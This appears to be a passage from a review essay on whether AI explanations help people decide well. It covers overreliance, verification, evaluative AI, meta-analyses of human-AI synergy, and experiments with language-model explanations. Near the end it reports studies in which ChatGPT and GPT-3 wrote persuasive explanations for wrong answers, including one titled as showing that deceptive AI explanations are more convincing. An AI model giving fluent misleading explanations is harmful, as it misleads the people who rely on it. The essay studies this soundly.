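The same form of explanation may let a reader check the AI's answer in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence alone. If it labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

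On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision, because a person can check the route just as easily however the AI found it. A list of a model's thousands of numerical weights would be faithful, but it would not help most people check the model's answer.

Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies and judged that the explanation did not allow verification in 24 of them. Of these, 21 showed no synergy. The other three did, but it was unclear whether the explanations had contributed. All five results where the explanation did allow verification showed synergy.

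The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were public, so knowing which ones had worked may have influenced their judgement. They also say that verifiability is a matter of degree. For instance, highlighting 90% of the route might be enough. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because defenders can always say that an explanation that failed to help was not verifiable enough.

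A stronger objection is that synergy doesn't require verification. A person who is five times as likely to override a wrong suggestion as a right one improves on an AI that is 80% accurate. They could do this without verifying any answers, by learning that the AI does badly on blurred scans. An explanation can also expose an obvious flaw. If a model diagnoses lung cancer but highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

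Fok and Weld accept that exposing flaws sometimes works, but give two reasons why it usually doesn't. An AI can be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, so the explanation raises no suspicion. It can also be right for a bad reason, which may lead the person to reject a correct answer. Even a verifiable explanation may allow a check in only one direction. If the AI's route crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but another route may exist. In some tasks, such as predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again, no explanation can settle the answer because it depends partly on events that have not happened yet.

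How easily people can verify an AI's reasoning also depends on its layout, and they may prefer a layout that makes checking harder. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people answers from GPT-5 with the reasoning laid out in six ways, and planted errors in some of them. Participants preferred layouts that started with a plan or split the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also mistook correct reasoning for flawed reasoning more often with the layouts they preferred. The study tested whether people could find a flawed step, which is only part of deciding whether to accept an answer.

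### Whether checking is worth the effort

Even when people can check a suggestion, they may choose not to. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is often such a choice. People weigh the effort of engaging with a task, by doing it themselves or by checking the AI's answer, against the benefit of getting it right. If the effort outweighs the benefit, they accept the suggestion without checking it.

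A simple version of the idea can be written as an inequality. Let V be the value of a right answer over a wrong one, d the chance that a check catches an error, and c the cost of checking. If checks never lead people to reject right suggestions, a check is worthwhile when

(1 − a) × d × V > c

Suppose a right answer earns £1 and a check catches three errors in four. Checking an 80% accurate AI is then worth 0.2 × 0.75 × £1, or 15p, while checking a 95% accurate AI is worth less than 4p. Someone who values the effort of checking at 10p should check the first AI but not the second. Synergy therefore becomes harder as an AI improves, because people have to be more selective about what they override and have less reason to make the checks that would let them be selective.

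The account also gives one reason why many explanations fail to reduce overreliance. Checking a written argument about a reading passage may require reading the passage, which is most of the work of answering the question. Checking the explanation then takes no less effort than doing the task alone. Vasconcelos and colleagues predict that explanations will reduce overreliance more when the task is hard and when the explanation is easy to check. They also expect less overreliance when more is at stake. Their maze experiments supported these predictions.

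One objection is that people have to decide whether to check before they know what a check would find. If they believe that an 80% accurate AI is 95% accurate, they will check too rarely even if they perfectly weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. Their overreliance comes from a mistaken belief, which an easier-to-read explanation may not correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention trust as another influence but leave it out of their analysis.

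The account could also explain almost anything after the fact, since one can always say that a person who didn't check must have found it too much effort. To guard against this, researchers have to measure the effort or its value separately. Vasconcelos and colleagues did this in one experiment by estimating how much money an explanation was worth to participants. A choice that is reasonable for the person making it can also still be bad for others. For example, a radiologist makes the effort to check an alert, but most of the benefit goes to the patient.

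### Evidence in place of a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes removing the AI's suggestion. He asks readers to imagine two friends with good judgement. Bluster always says what to do and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most decision aids behave like Bluster, and calls the alternative "evaluative AI".

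His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding as evidence in favour, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. The doctor can then look at the evidence for and against melanoma.

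Miller bases evaluative AI on research showing that experts tend to think of a few likely options by intuition and then test them. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. Those who quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Because this process takes time, Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, for which a person is accountable.

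Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version of this using a measure called weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a feature x, it is

weight of evidence = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

If 60% of expensive houses but only 20% of other houses have a fireplace, a fireplace is three times as likely in an expensive house. The logarithm of 3 is positive, so a fireplace counts as evidence for a high price. A negative logarithm would count as evidence against it. If the features are independent within each price class, these logarithms can be added up as weights.

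In one experiment, 302 people judged whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three prices, but no prediction. The AI was wrong about half the houses. People who saw its prediction agreed with it 74% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 53% for those who saw only the evidence. But the second group also disagreed with the AI more often when it was right (24% against 18%). The two groups took about the same time.

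Whether catching more of the AI's errors is worth rejecting more of its right answers depends on how often the AI is right. If these rates held for any AI, and overriding a wrong prediction always led to the right answer, then by the formula for joint accuracy, showing the evidence alone would be better only if the AI was right less than about 76% of the time. In reality, the rates would probably change with the AI's accuracy, and with three prices to choose from, a person who rejects a wrong one may choose another wrong one.

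A more recent result also supports Miller, but the same caution applies. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, had 450 people report illegal posts on a simulated social network and choose which law each post broke. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against several laws chose more accurately than those who saw one suggested law with a rationale. When it was right, the single suggestion led to faster decisions. Each participant with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and wrong help on another, so wrong help was far more common than it would be with a good system.

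Removing the recommendation also doesn't fully hide it. If all hypotheses start out equally likely, the AI would have recommended the one with the most evidence in its favour, and people can often see which one that is. For one house in the study by Le and colleagues, all the evidence for a medium price was positive, and every participant chose medium, although the right answer was high.

Miller himself also objects that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, but he hopes they will pay more attention if they control what they look at. In a preregistered experiment, Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, asked people to estimate how likely each of four individuals was to earn more than the median income, with a bonus of up to £6 for accuracy. One group could click to see the evidence for and against. Despite this control and the bonus,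 they engaged only superficially with the evidence, and their estimates were not significantly better. However, they had to click before seeing any evidence, whereas Le's participants saw some from the start.

A design can also change which errors people make without changing how many. In signal detection theory, the ability to tell two kinds of case apart is separate from the threshold for saying yes. If H is the share of real cases to which a person says yes, F is the share of other cases to which they say yes, and Z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, then

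ability = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A person with H = 80% and F = 20% has an ability of about 1.7 and a threshold of 0. With H = 90% and F = 34%, the ability is the same but the threshold falls to about −0.4. If half the cases are real, accuracy falls only from 80% to 78%, but there are many more false alarms.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports a shift of this kind. In the study, 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the designs, but every design with a recommendation lowered people's threshold. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation had about the same threshold as people without AI, but they were the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.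 Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their thresholds were no different.

Benk and Miller consider the lower threshold a hidden bias, and it could lead a forensic analyst matching suspects to make more false accusations. But people without AI were reluctant to say yes in this task, so the lower threshold brought people with AI closer to neutral. A lower threshold might be an improvement in screening for blood clots, where a miss can be fatal.

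## Experiments on explanations of classifier predictions

Most experiments on explanations have used classifiers, which sort cases into categories, or similar models that estimate a number such as a price. In the standard design, people judge a series of cases for which the experimenter knows the right answers. The experimenter randomly assigns each person to work without AI, to see the AI's prediction for each case, or to see the prediction with an explanation.

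Suppose the three groups get 65%, 75% and 76% of cases right. Someone who compares only the first and last groups could report that "explainable AI" raises accuracy by 11 points, although 10 of those points come from the prediction and only one from the explanation. To find out whether there is synergy, the experimenter also needs to know how accurate the AI is alone.

### Early results

Several early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked again at those studies and noticed that the AI alone would have done better still. Four of their examples are:

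| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51% right | 87% right | 75% right |
| Predicting someone's income category | 65% right | 75% right | 73% right |
| Judging nutrition | 46% right | 75% right | 74% right |
| Estimating house prices | $331,000 average error | $200,000 average error | $232,000 average error |

With a gap this large, an explanation can look helpful just because it persuades people to agree with the AI more often.

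Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 participants judge whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answer law school admission questions. The comparison group saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, this was usually highlighted words that had influenced the prediction, and for the law school questions it was a written argument.

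People working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone in every condition, but they did not do significantly better with explanations than when shown the AI's confidence. Explanations often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A pilot study with 150 people suggests how explanations can increase acceptance of wrong predictions. One beer review began with praise and ended with criticism. If the software highlighted only the praise, a reader could stop there and accept the wrong prediction. The increase was smaller when the software highlighted positive and negative words in different colours. But people who saw both did worse overall than those who saw only the words supporting the prediction.

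Bansal and colleagues then tried an adaptive version, which explained only the predicted answer when the AI was confident and also explained the alternative when it was not. This seemed to move people's agreement with the AI in the right direction, but it did not significantly improve final accuracy.

A more direct way to explain a model is to show how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues did this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Some people saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. The model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the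 same predictions, so only the presentation of the model could explain differences between the groups.

In the first experiment, people practised on ten apartments and learned the actual price of each. For each of twelve more apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were far too high.

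People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, even though doing so would have made their estimates more accurate. On the two odd apartments, they corrected the model's mistakes less than people who did not see the weights. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results.

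The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People were also better at correcting the model's mistakes in the third experiment, where they made their own estimate before seeing the model. That comparison is weaker because it is between separate experiments rather than between randomised groups.

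In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy without AI was 73%. A standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps on the chest X-rays. The researchers also showed predictions from deliberately biased models, including one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The biased models' heat maps highlighted parts of the image that had little to do with the diagnosis, which should have warned clinicians, but they did little or nothing to protect clinicians from being misled.

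### When an explanation makes checking easier

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues show that explanations can reduce overreliance. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone (83.5% in pilot studies). The explanation was the AI's route, drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route always crossed a wall.

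There were 731 participants in five experiments, the second and third of which also reused data from earlier ones.

| Experiment | New participants | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw the route | Seeing the route reduced overreliance in hard mazes, with no clear effect in easy or medium ones |
| 2 | 170 | Route drawn on the maze, or written as "left, up, right" | Less overreliance with the drawn route |
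| 3 | 31 | How obvious the route made an error | No overreliance when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | Less overreliance with the larger bonus |
| 5 | 76 | Difficulty of the maze and of the explanation | People put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations of harder mazes |

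The easy mazes were 10 squares wide and the hard ones 50, so checking a drawn route saved much more effort in the hard ones. The written directions took so much effort to follow that people given them overrelied on the AI about as much as people given no explanation.

The blue route is the clearest success in the table, but only 15 people saw it, and it required software that could detect where the AI had gone wrong. A hospital with such software could correct the suggestion instead of colouring it. Even the ordinary route made every error visible, which few real explanations do. For example, a heat map over a false alarm can look just like one over a real clot.

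A later experiment seems to contradict the maze results. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. All saw an AI's prediction, and about half also saw highlights on the words that counted most for or against it. The highlights reduced agreement with wrong predictions when the decision was easy. The benefit shrank as decisions got harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights agreed with the AI's mistakes slightly more often than people without them.

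The two studies mean different things by "hard". Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, then

difficulty = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The 0.2 is there because with five professions, the most popular answer must get at least 20% of the choices. Difficulty is 0 if everyone agrees and 0.5 if 60% choose the most popular answer. A biography with a high score is ambiguous, and reading it for longer may not make the right profession clear. A large maze, by contrast, takes a lot of work but has one definite answer, which a drawn route makes easy to confirm.

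Both results fit Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. Highlighted words can remind a reader of the clear evidence in an easy biography, but they can't resolve an ambiguous one. Many of the cases doctors want help with are also ambiguous, because the image could support more than one diagnosis.

The evidence for this pattern is modest, however. Zhang and colleagues used only 14 biographies on which the AI was wrong. The effect varied significantly with difficulty for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). They also grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and measured how much the AI increased agreement with the wrong answer compared with having no AI. Highlights made no significant difference to this increase in any group.

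### Incorrect explanations

An explanation can be wrong even when the prediction is right. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, studied this with 136 people, most of them recruited through birdwatching and conservation groups or for their work with nature. Participants named the bird species in a photograph, saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and could then change their own answer. For some participants, the explanation was a written description of the bird. For others, it was the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data.

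Each person judged twelve birds, three for each combination of a right or wrong prediction with a correct or incorrect explanation. An explanation counted as correct if it matched the species the AI had predicted. In one case with an incorrect explanation, the AI rightly identified a Nashville warbler, but the three "similar" photographs showed a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart.

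Incorrect explanations did the most harm to people who knew little about birds. With the AI's help, those who saw photographs named 49% of the birds correctly when the explanations were correct and 37% when they were incorrect. For those who saw written descriptions, the figures were 49% and 43%. A quick test at the start identified 83 participants as experts. They got 55% right with photographs and 57% with descriptions, which was better than both the AI's 50% and their own accuracy without help.

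But correct explanations could mislead the experts. When they had named a bird correctly and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 57% of the time if the three photographs showed a mixture of species, but only 29% of the time if all three showed the species the AI had wrongly predicted. Written descriptions had no such effect. Designers who make explanations match predictions more reliably may therefore make wrong predictions more convincing, unless the AI also makes fewer mistakes.

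Everyone in this experiment saw explanations, so it can't show whether the participants would have done better without any. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) compared 274 people who received AI advice alone or with feature attributions, examples or both. None of the explanations improved reliance compared with the advice alone. Examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to understand, but people who saw them relied more on wrong advice. In the apartment-price experiment, too, understanding a model better did not help people catch its mistakes.

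### Feature explanations in price judgements

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined why people accept wrong advice that comes with an explanation. They asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. About half of them also saw SHAP values, which show how much individual features of the car contributed to the AI's answer.

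The underlying model was 98% accurate. To get enough errors, the researchers altered some of its inputs until it was right for only half the cars. They then counted helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and harmful switches, from a right answer to the AI's wrong one. People made an average of 0.6 helpful switches and 1.0 harmful ones.

After the task, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI was and how much responsibility it had for the outcome. The researchers fitted a statistical model to these ratings, in which greater perceived transparency went with harmful switches in three ways:

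| Route from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 | +0.211 |
| Through giving the AI responsibility | 0.664 × 0.327 | +0.217 |
| Total | | +0.173 |

The numbers are standardised, so a total of 0.173 means that people who rated transparency one standard deviation higher made about 0.17 standard deviations more harmful switches. On this account, an explanation helps people notice errors, but it also makes the AI seem more competent and more responsible for the result, which increases harmful switches more than noticing errors reduces them.

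That is a plausible explanation of overreliance, but the experiment gives it only limited support. The researchers randomised who saw explanations, but not trust or feelings of responsibility, which they measured after the task. Someone who had switched to the AI's answer several times might have rated it as more competent to justify switching. The correlation between seeing an explanation and making harmful switches was also only about 0.1, which chance could produce with 200 people. The results therefore show that people who found the AI transparent followed more of its mistakes, but not that the SHAP values caused them to.

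### Pooled evidence

Single experiments differ in task, participants and AI, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses. To put results such as percentages of right answers and errors in dollars on one scale, they use Hedges' g, which measures the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

g = J × (average with AI − average of the comparison) / s

Here, s is the standard deviation of scores within the groups, pooled across them, and J is a correction for small samples. With N participants in total, J is approximately 1 − 3 / (4N − 9). Suppose ten radiologists with AI average 80%, ten without it average 74%, and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points. The difference is 0.6 standard deviations, J is about 0.96, and g is about 0.57.

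Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64). If scores follow a normal curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse on average than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (synergy, g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

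The average conceals large differences. When people were better than the AI, synergy was positive (0.46). When the AI was better, it was negative (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single earlier study, which used the same interface for both and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
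| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, people and AI together were nine percentage points more accurate than the better of the two alone. In the hotel review task, the AI raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but they would have done better by accepting all its suggestions. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI is right.

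Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected synergy or augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore propose that researchers focus less on them and more on the kind of task and the division of labour. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. Their average synergy was positive (0.22), but with so few results this could be due to chance.

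This is not a very sensitive test of explanations, because the experiments it compares also differed in many other ways. The differences between classifying birds and predicting house prices could easily hide a small benefit. Haag (2026) made a more direct comparison in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, using experiments from 27 articles. In each experiment, separate groups made binary decisions, such as yes or no, and Haag compared those groups with each other.

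People who had AI predictions with explanations did considerably better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who had AI predictions without explanations (g = 0.09, confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of accuracy is 10 percentage points, the second difference is less than one extra correct answer in 100. Most of the benefit of "explainable AI" in these experiments therefore came from the AI's predictions.

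Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each study for flaws that could bias its results, such as poorly documented randomisation or selective reporting. Explanations added 0.05 in the studies with a low risk of bias, which was not significantly different from zero, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. The estimates by type of explanation were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance.

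Explanations can influence people even when their average effect is close to zero. In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, explanations changed many decisions, some for the better and some for the worse. Haag measured overall accuracy, which can't separate these effects.

### Outcome feedback

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that the pooled results are too pessimistic because most experiments gave people no chance to learn. They checked the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that only ten included outcome feedback, which means telling participants the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

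They then estimated synergy with and without feedback. The brackets show 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| **All studies** | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| **Studies with explanations** | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

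Among studies with explanations, synergy was clearly negative without feedback. With feedback, the estimate was positive but its interval included zero, so these data don't establish that explanations and feedback together produce synergy. The evidence for a difference between studies with and without feedback is stronger than the evidence for synergy. Among studies without explanations, Berger and colleagues found no evidence that feedback mattered.

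Combining explanations with feedback might help people learn when to distrust an AI's suggestions. Suppose a radiologist sees a heat map with every alert and later learns whether there was a clot. After enough cases, they may notice that alerts are usually false when the highlighted patch lies where an artery branches. The feedback identifies the false alarms, and the heat maps show what they have in common. Without feedback, the radiologist can still check each heat map against the scan, but has no reliable way to learn which heat maps to distrust.

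However, none of the pooled studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not. The experiments with feedback may have had easier tasks, more motivated participants or a less accurate AI, any of which could have raised synergy. Only three of the ten papers reported how people's use of the AI changed from case to case, which would show whether they were learning. A proper test would randomise both explanations and feedback, giving four groups, and follow each group over many cases.

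Experimenters often have reasons for leaving feedback out. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave it during practice but removed it in the main task so that people's opinion of the AI would stay the same. Matschak and colleagues left it out to isolate the effect of the explanation. Neither Spitzer and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues gave feedback during their tasks. The results of these studies may apply to jobs in which people rarely find out whether they were right, but they are a poorer guide to jobs in which people find out soon after deciding.

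### Experiments that tell people too little

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified human decision experiments considered harmful*, as summarised by Berger and colleagues, that many experiments on AI advice don't give participants enough information to identify the best response. Researchers who conclude from these experiments that people use AI irrationally may be wrong and too pessimistic.

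Zhang and colleagues, for example, didn't tell participants how accurate the AI was, and it was right for about 74% of the biographies. A reader might think a biography is 80% likely to describe a professor, while the AI predicts teacher. Whether the reader should switch depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with someone this confident, which the participants had no way to know. A reader who overestimated the AI's accuracy could therefore have accepted its mistakes without reasoning badly.

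Comparing people with Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker shows how much more accurate those people could have been. It shows that they reasoned badly only if they had the same information about the AI as the ideal decision-maker. To support a claim of bias, an experimenter could tell participants what they earn for a right answer, how common each answer is, and how reliable the AI is in different kinds of cases, or let them learn these things from feedback.

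This criticism doesn't change the accuracy results. Readers who accepted the AI's wrong prediction of a profession still got the answer wrong, and in a hospital a reasonable mistake would harm a patient as much as a careless one. But the criticism does change the remedy. If people overrely on the AI because they don't know where it fails, telling them where it fails may help more than making them think harder.

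### What results from older models can show now

The AI systems in these experiments are far behind current ones, but this matters less where the researchers decided how often the AI would be wrong, as they did in many of the experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated the AI, Bansal and colleagues selected cases to match its accuracy to people's, and Matschak and colleagues corrupted the inputs of a model that was nearly always right. A newer model would have made little difference to what those participants saw. Better classifiers also don't make the finding that highlighted words can make a wrong answer more convincing out of date, because it is about readers.

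The pooled averages depend more on when the experiments were run. Synergy depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better at the task, and also varied with the year of publication, even though Vaccaro and colleagues covered only three and a half years. AI has since overtaken people at more tasks. If the pattern holds, people will gain more from using AI at those tasks but will more often make its answers worse when they override it. The figure of −0.23 is therefore an average for experiments from 2020 to 2023 and should not serve as an estimate for a current system.

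Error rates have changed too. The suggestions were wrong in one case out of five for participants in the maze study, and in one out of two for those judging birds or cars. A person working with a system that errs once in 200 cases may check less carefully, and has far fewer chances to learn what its errors look like. Experiments with 12 or 30 cases can't show how people behave after months of suggestions that are nearly always right.

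## Experiments on explanations written by language models

A heat map highlights part of an image, but the viewer has to work out why that part matters. A language model can state the reason, add facts that were not in the input, and cite sources for them. This gives the reader more to check, but text can also go wrong in more ways than a heat map can. It may name the wrong artery, contradict itself or leave out a step, and still read well.

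Language models can write fluent explanations for both right and wrong answers, so fluency is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. To prepare an experiment, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each of twelve questions was right, and then why a wrong answer was right. It wrote a tidy paragraph each time. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, did much the same with an older model, GPT-3. The honest and misleading explanations they selected did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity.

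### More agreement, but no better screening

MIT Solve runs yearly competitions for ventures that tackle social problems. In the first round of judging, screeners decide whether each entry should advance. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in this round, in which 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions about 48 entries. The experiment compared three conditions: no AI, a recommendation from the language model GPT-4 to pass or fail the entry, and the same kind of recommendation with a written rationale.

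Across both AI conditions, with and without a rationale, screeners were 19% more likely to side with the AI's recommendation than screeners without AI, and they screened better. Adding a rationale made them follow the AI more often but did not improve the quality of their screening. Rationales also appeared to lead screeners to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, breaks the effect down by type of criterion. Screeners could settle objective criteria with facts, while subjective criteria called for an opinion. On subjective criteria, screeners followed GPT-4's recommendations 12 percentage points more often when it gave a rationale. The rationale made no significant difference on objective criteria.

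Mouse movements suggest a possible reason. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on objective grounds, screeners who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they were shown a rationale. They may have checked the claim and found it wrong. But the amount of clicking was not randomised, so they may instead have already disagreed and been looking for reasons.

The setting is more realistic than most because the ventures were entries in a real competition. However, there is no list of correct answers for which ventures deserve to advance, so the quality of decisions is harder to measure than it is for a diagnosis.

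### Better diagnoses with step-by-step text

A randomised experiment with radiologists suggests the opposite. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from an image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description of the patient and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed in a diagnosis, which is harder than choosing from a list, and had no time limit.

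One group of 24 worked without AI. The other three groups each saw GPT-4's output in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a step-by-step argument leading to one diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was right | Gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
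|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first item | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step argument | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation itself was correct. For the ranked list, both columns refer to the first item.

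Radiologists who saw the step-by-step argument were also 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues believe the written steps helped radiologists judge when GPT-4 was wrong. Consistent with this, radiologists who saw the ranked list accepted most of its wrong first choices, perhaps because the five options made the list seem complete.

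The comparison with the single diagnosis fits less well with the idea that the steps exposed GPT-4's errors. If they had, radiologists who read the steps should have repeated fewer wrong diagnoses than those who saw no reasoning, but they repeated about as many. When GPT-4 was right, they agreed with it more often than the other group did, most clearly when its explanation contained a mistake (94% against 81%).

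### One more right answer

Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its answers, which complicates the comparison. It got 16 of the 20 cases right, compared with 15 when it gave a single diagnosis, so the radiologists who read the steps had more accurate advice as well as more text.

By a rough calculation, the extra right answer could account for about 1 to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point advantage. Each case is worth 5 points of a radiologist's score. When GPT-4's step-by-step answer was right, radiologists gave the same diagnosis over 90% of the time. When a single diagnosis from GPT-4 was wrong, they repeated it in 25% to 31% of cases, so they could have been right in 75% at most. Replacing one wrong suggestion with a right one would therefore add about 4.5 points to their average score if they never found the right diagnosis by themselves, and about 1 point if they always found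 it when they overrode GPT-4.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still outperformed the single-diagnosis group (p = 0.016). They also compared the groups only on cases where all three formats were correct or all three were incorrect. On those cases, accuracy was 90% with a single diagnosis, 94% with the step-by-step argument and 96% with the ranked list, and the step-by-step argument had no significant effect.

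They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help made the most difference. It also leaves out a lot of data. The reported percentages would fit a set of just eight cases, which is too few to rule out a useful effect.

The experiment gives good evidence that radiologists do better with this kind of system than with no AI, but weaker evidence that the written reasoning causes the improvement. It also shows augmentation without synergy, because GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

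### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by preparing every answer in advance, so they could add or remove an explanation without changing the answer. They asked 308 people factual questions such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" Each person saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three clickable sources, both, or neither.

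| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Right accepted + wrong overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 89% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 105% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 103% |

The last column shows the sum from the first section, which is about 100% for people who accept answers at random. It starts below 100% because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones.

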